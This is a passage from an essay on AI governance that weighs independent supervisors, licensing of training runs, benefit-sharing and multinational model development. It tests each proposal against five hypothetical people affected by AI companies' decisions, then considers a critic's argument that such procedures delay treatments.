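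If a company may decide alone whether to risk a mistake that nobody can undo, a hearing does not give the people it endangers enough protection, and they have a case for an outside body that can refuse permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while that can still make a difference. They would give the power to stop the action to an independent supervisor, at first by contract and later by law. The supervisor would see the whole decision record, including the names of employees who objected, which the public would not see.

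*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) had already described how governments might do this. Companies would first have to notify a regulator of a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval before starting, as is required for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Governments could deny advanced chips to any company that refused. Only five to ten companies can afford such runs, so the regulator would receive few applications.

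All five people would get much the same protection, but none would have a say in the company's decisions. This suits the person born in 2090 best, because they cannot use a complaints office or a ballot. The farmer would not have to rely on Chad's bargaining power. No individual would have a veto, and nobody would have to estimate each person's stake, as they would under proportional influence.

A supervisor's mistake can do serious harm. A company that signed such a contract alone might lose its place at the frontier while its rivals carried on, and patients could wait longer for a treatment because of a danger that turned out not to exist. A national regulator might also use the power to favour its own citizens, as the US government did with the June export order, so its authority should cover safety but not who gets to use the model.

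### A share of the gains

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) aims to spread AI's gains to countries that current trends are likely to leave out. It has three parts: redistributing money, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

The farmer and the labeller would probably gain the most, perhaps through cheap medical models for clinics in Chad and training for Kenyan engineers. The Lyon owner and the US citizen might have to help pay for these benefits because they live in rich countries. The person born in 2090 would benefit if the schools and clinics lasted.

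The basis of the claim affects whether a share of the gains is owed or is a gift. If the labeller helped produce the gains, a share of them is payment, and the company may not stop paying when it loses interest, whereas a government that shares its gains only out of generosity may stop whenever it likes. The farmer contributed nothing, so he needs an argument such as Nussbaum's, that he is owed a decent minimum, or Caney's, that his daughter is owed an equal chance. Neither argument by itself shows that an AI company must pay, and a tax on all rich people might be fairer.

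Wiaterek and Snoeij, who co-wrote the framework, had been pessimistic a few months earlier. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) warns that sharing can recreate the dependence it is supposed to end. Poor countries have usually failed to get the benefits of medical research that uses their genetic resources, and they have also been left behind in space, despite decades of talk about exploring it for all humankind. Wiaterek and Snoeij think the United States or China could use shared AI to win allies, much as governments use foreign aid.

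The main drawback of benefit sharing seems to be dependence, more than the expense. If the farmer's clinic came to rely on an American model, his family would get better care but could lose it to an export ban. The framework's safety rules could increase this dependence, because whoever decides which capabilities are too dangerous to share also decides which ones Chad may have. Benefit sharing therefore needs terms that the giver cannot change at will.

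### Building models jointly

Countries that depend on foreign models could build their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" develop frontier models together. These are countries with real AI capabilities but too few resources to compete alone. The paper estimates that the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. But 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The members would pool their computers, data and staff, roughly as European countries did for the physics laboratory CERN.

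Abecassis and colleagues want members' firms to have guaranteed, cheap access to the joint models. This is what the Lyon owner most needs, because an American order could no longer shut her product down overnight. She could also vote for one of the governments in charge. Belfield's version would protect her less well, because the United States, which cut her off in June, would lead the joint project with its allies.

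The other four would get much less. The US citizen might see more competition. The labeller might find work with the new project, but she would have no more control over her wages unless Kenya joined and insisted on it. Chad is unlikely to qualify as a bridge power, and under some of the suggested licensing arrangements members would benefit in proportion to what they put in. The farmer would then face one more developer whose decisions he could not influence. The same would be true of the person born in 2090, unless the project made AI development safer overall.

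Abecassis and colleagues expect the infrastructure to cost tens of billions of dollars. They project that the largest computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028 and a leading training run almost $7 billion. These figures may be too low. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion, many of them multiyear, in the eleven months to August 2026. The project would also need American chips, at least at first, so it would reduce its members' dependence without ending it. And if every member had to agree to each decision, the project could fall behind. To avoid this, Abecassis and colleagues would leave most decisions to appointed managers, but that brings back some of the distance between the Lyon owner and the people who decide.

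### The case for asking for less

A critic could accept that outsiders have claims against AI companies but want to keep them narrow. Suppose a model would help researchers find a treatment that saves 500 lives a day. If a hearing delayed the treatment by sixty days, 30,000 people would die waiting. Those people have claims too, and few of them would attend the hearing. A company that only had to avoid harm and repair any harm it caused could move faster.

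This argument is strong when a procedure delays a treatment. Often the procedure would cause no delay, because a company can hold a hearing while it prepares its data and computers. The critic also has to count the people a rushed model might kill. But he is right that each additional procedure needs its own justification, and that a rule requiring a worldwide consultation before every training run would be hard to defend.

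He can also object that foreign governments may not speak for their citizens. Mahamat Idriss Déby took power in Chad in 2021 at the head of a military council, and in October 2025 parliament removed the limit on how many terms a president may serve. If an international body gave Chad a vote on AI development, Déby's government would cast it and might trade it for surveillance software, which the farmer has no reason to want. Democratic governments also have their own interests. Australia's government is trying to persuade AI companies to train their models there, partly because it hopes for more influence over them, and that could make it reluctant to punish one.

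This seems a good reason not to treat a government's consent as the farmer's own, but it is a weaker reason to give him nothing, because some entitlements do not go through a government. The Espoo Convention entitles the public across the border, as well as the state, to a hearing, and anyone can read a published decision record. In the Medicare case, an email in August would not have delayed anyone's treatment, and the agency could have received it without speaking for all Australians.
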